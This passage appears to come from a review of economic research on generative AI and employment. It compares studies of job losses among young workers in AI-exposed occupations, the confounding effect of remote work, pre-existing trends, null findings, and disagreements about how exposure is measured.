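*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that exposure measures predict changes in employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The losses were concentrated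 where AI use mostly automates tasks instead of assisting people with them, a distinction that concerns how people use AI rather than the content of their jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that an update put the gap at 19 per cent by June 2026.

Other studies have similar results. Gan cites work by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who followed about 65 million US workers through their CVs. At firms that advertised jobs for people to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9 per cent within six quarters relative to other firms, mainly because the firms hired fewer people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) mentions similar declines among young workers in Sweden, and a relative fall in online job advertisements for exposed occupations across 110 economies.

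The main objection is that exposure to AI overlaps with the ability to work remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposed occupations are largely those that people can do from home. According to Gan, when they allowed for both exposure and remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared. The taxonomy helps explain the overlap, because Sostero and colleagues' telework index, like exposure to AI, depends on a lack of physical tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their result holds when they leave out occupations that people can do remotely, so the two findings conflict. *The Capability Transfer* quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence is not yet enough to attribute the pattern to either cause.

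Gan studied US employment over a longer period, using figures for 323 groups of white-collar occupations. The table shows how many percentage points more slowly an occupation grew each year than one whose score was 0.2 lower.

| Score | 2016–19 | 2019–22 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' exposure | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gan's execution share | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT. The growth gap widened after 2022 compared with the pandemic years, but the difference from 2016–19 is not statistically significant. The gap for execution shows no break. That gap lies mostly between broad families of occupations, such as office support and health care, and shrinks to an insignificant size within them. A researcher who looked only at 2022 to 2025 could easily mistake an old trend for an effect of AI.

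Several studies find no effect on employment. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites two, by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, that found no distinct decline in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models appeared. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that an analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much people used Claude for their tasks. They found no detectable change in employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the most exposed occupations after 2023. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly through jobs and hardly through pay.

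The studies may disagree partly because they count different workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 16 per cent, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.6 per cent. A study of whole occupations could miss this decline even if a study of young workers found it. Gan looked for a separate effect on younger workers and found none, but used survey data that omit people who never get a first job in the occupation.

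The results also depend on which exposure score is used. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found that no single one predicted unemployment risk well. A combination of five explained about 30 per cent of the differences between occupations. By contrast, Dominski and Lee (2025) updated their scores as AI improved and found that employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. At that rate, a 30-point difference in exposure would mean a fall in employment of 17 to 26 points, which is hard to reconcile with the studies that found no effect.

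Lee (2026), one of the two researchers behind that estimate, urges caution in *Position* because employers adopt AI where they expect the highest return, not everywhere it can do a task. A firm may buy AI because it cannot find enough staff, in which case the shortage came before the AI. Exposure scores avoid some of this problem because they do not depend on any firm's decision, but for the same reason they cannot show which firms have adopted AI.

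AI's effects within jobs are just as hard to establish. In Henseke's data, workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than others to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. Henseke also compared groups of occupations across countries, to separate the effect of AI from changes already under way in some jobs, and found no clear effect. The interviews took place mostly in the first half of 2024, before employers had much time to reorganise work around AI.
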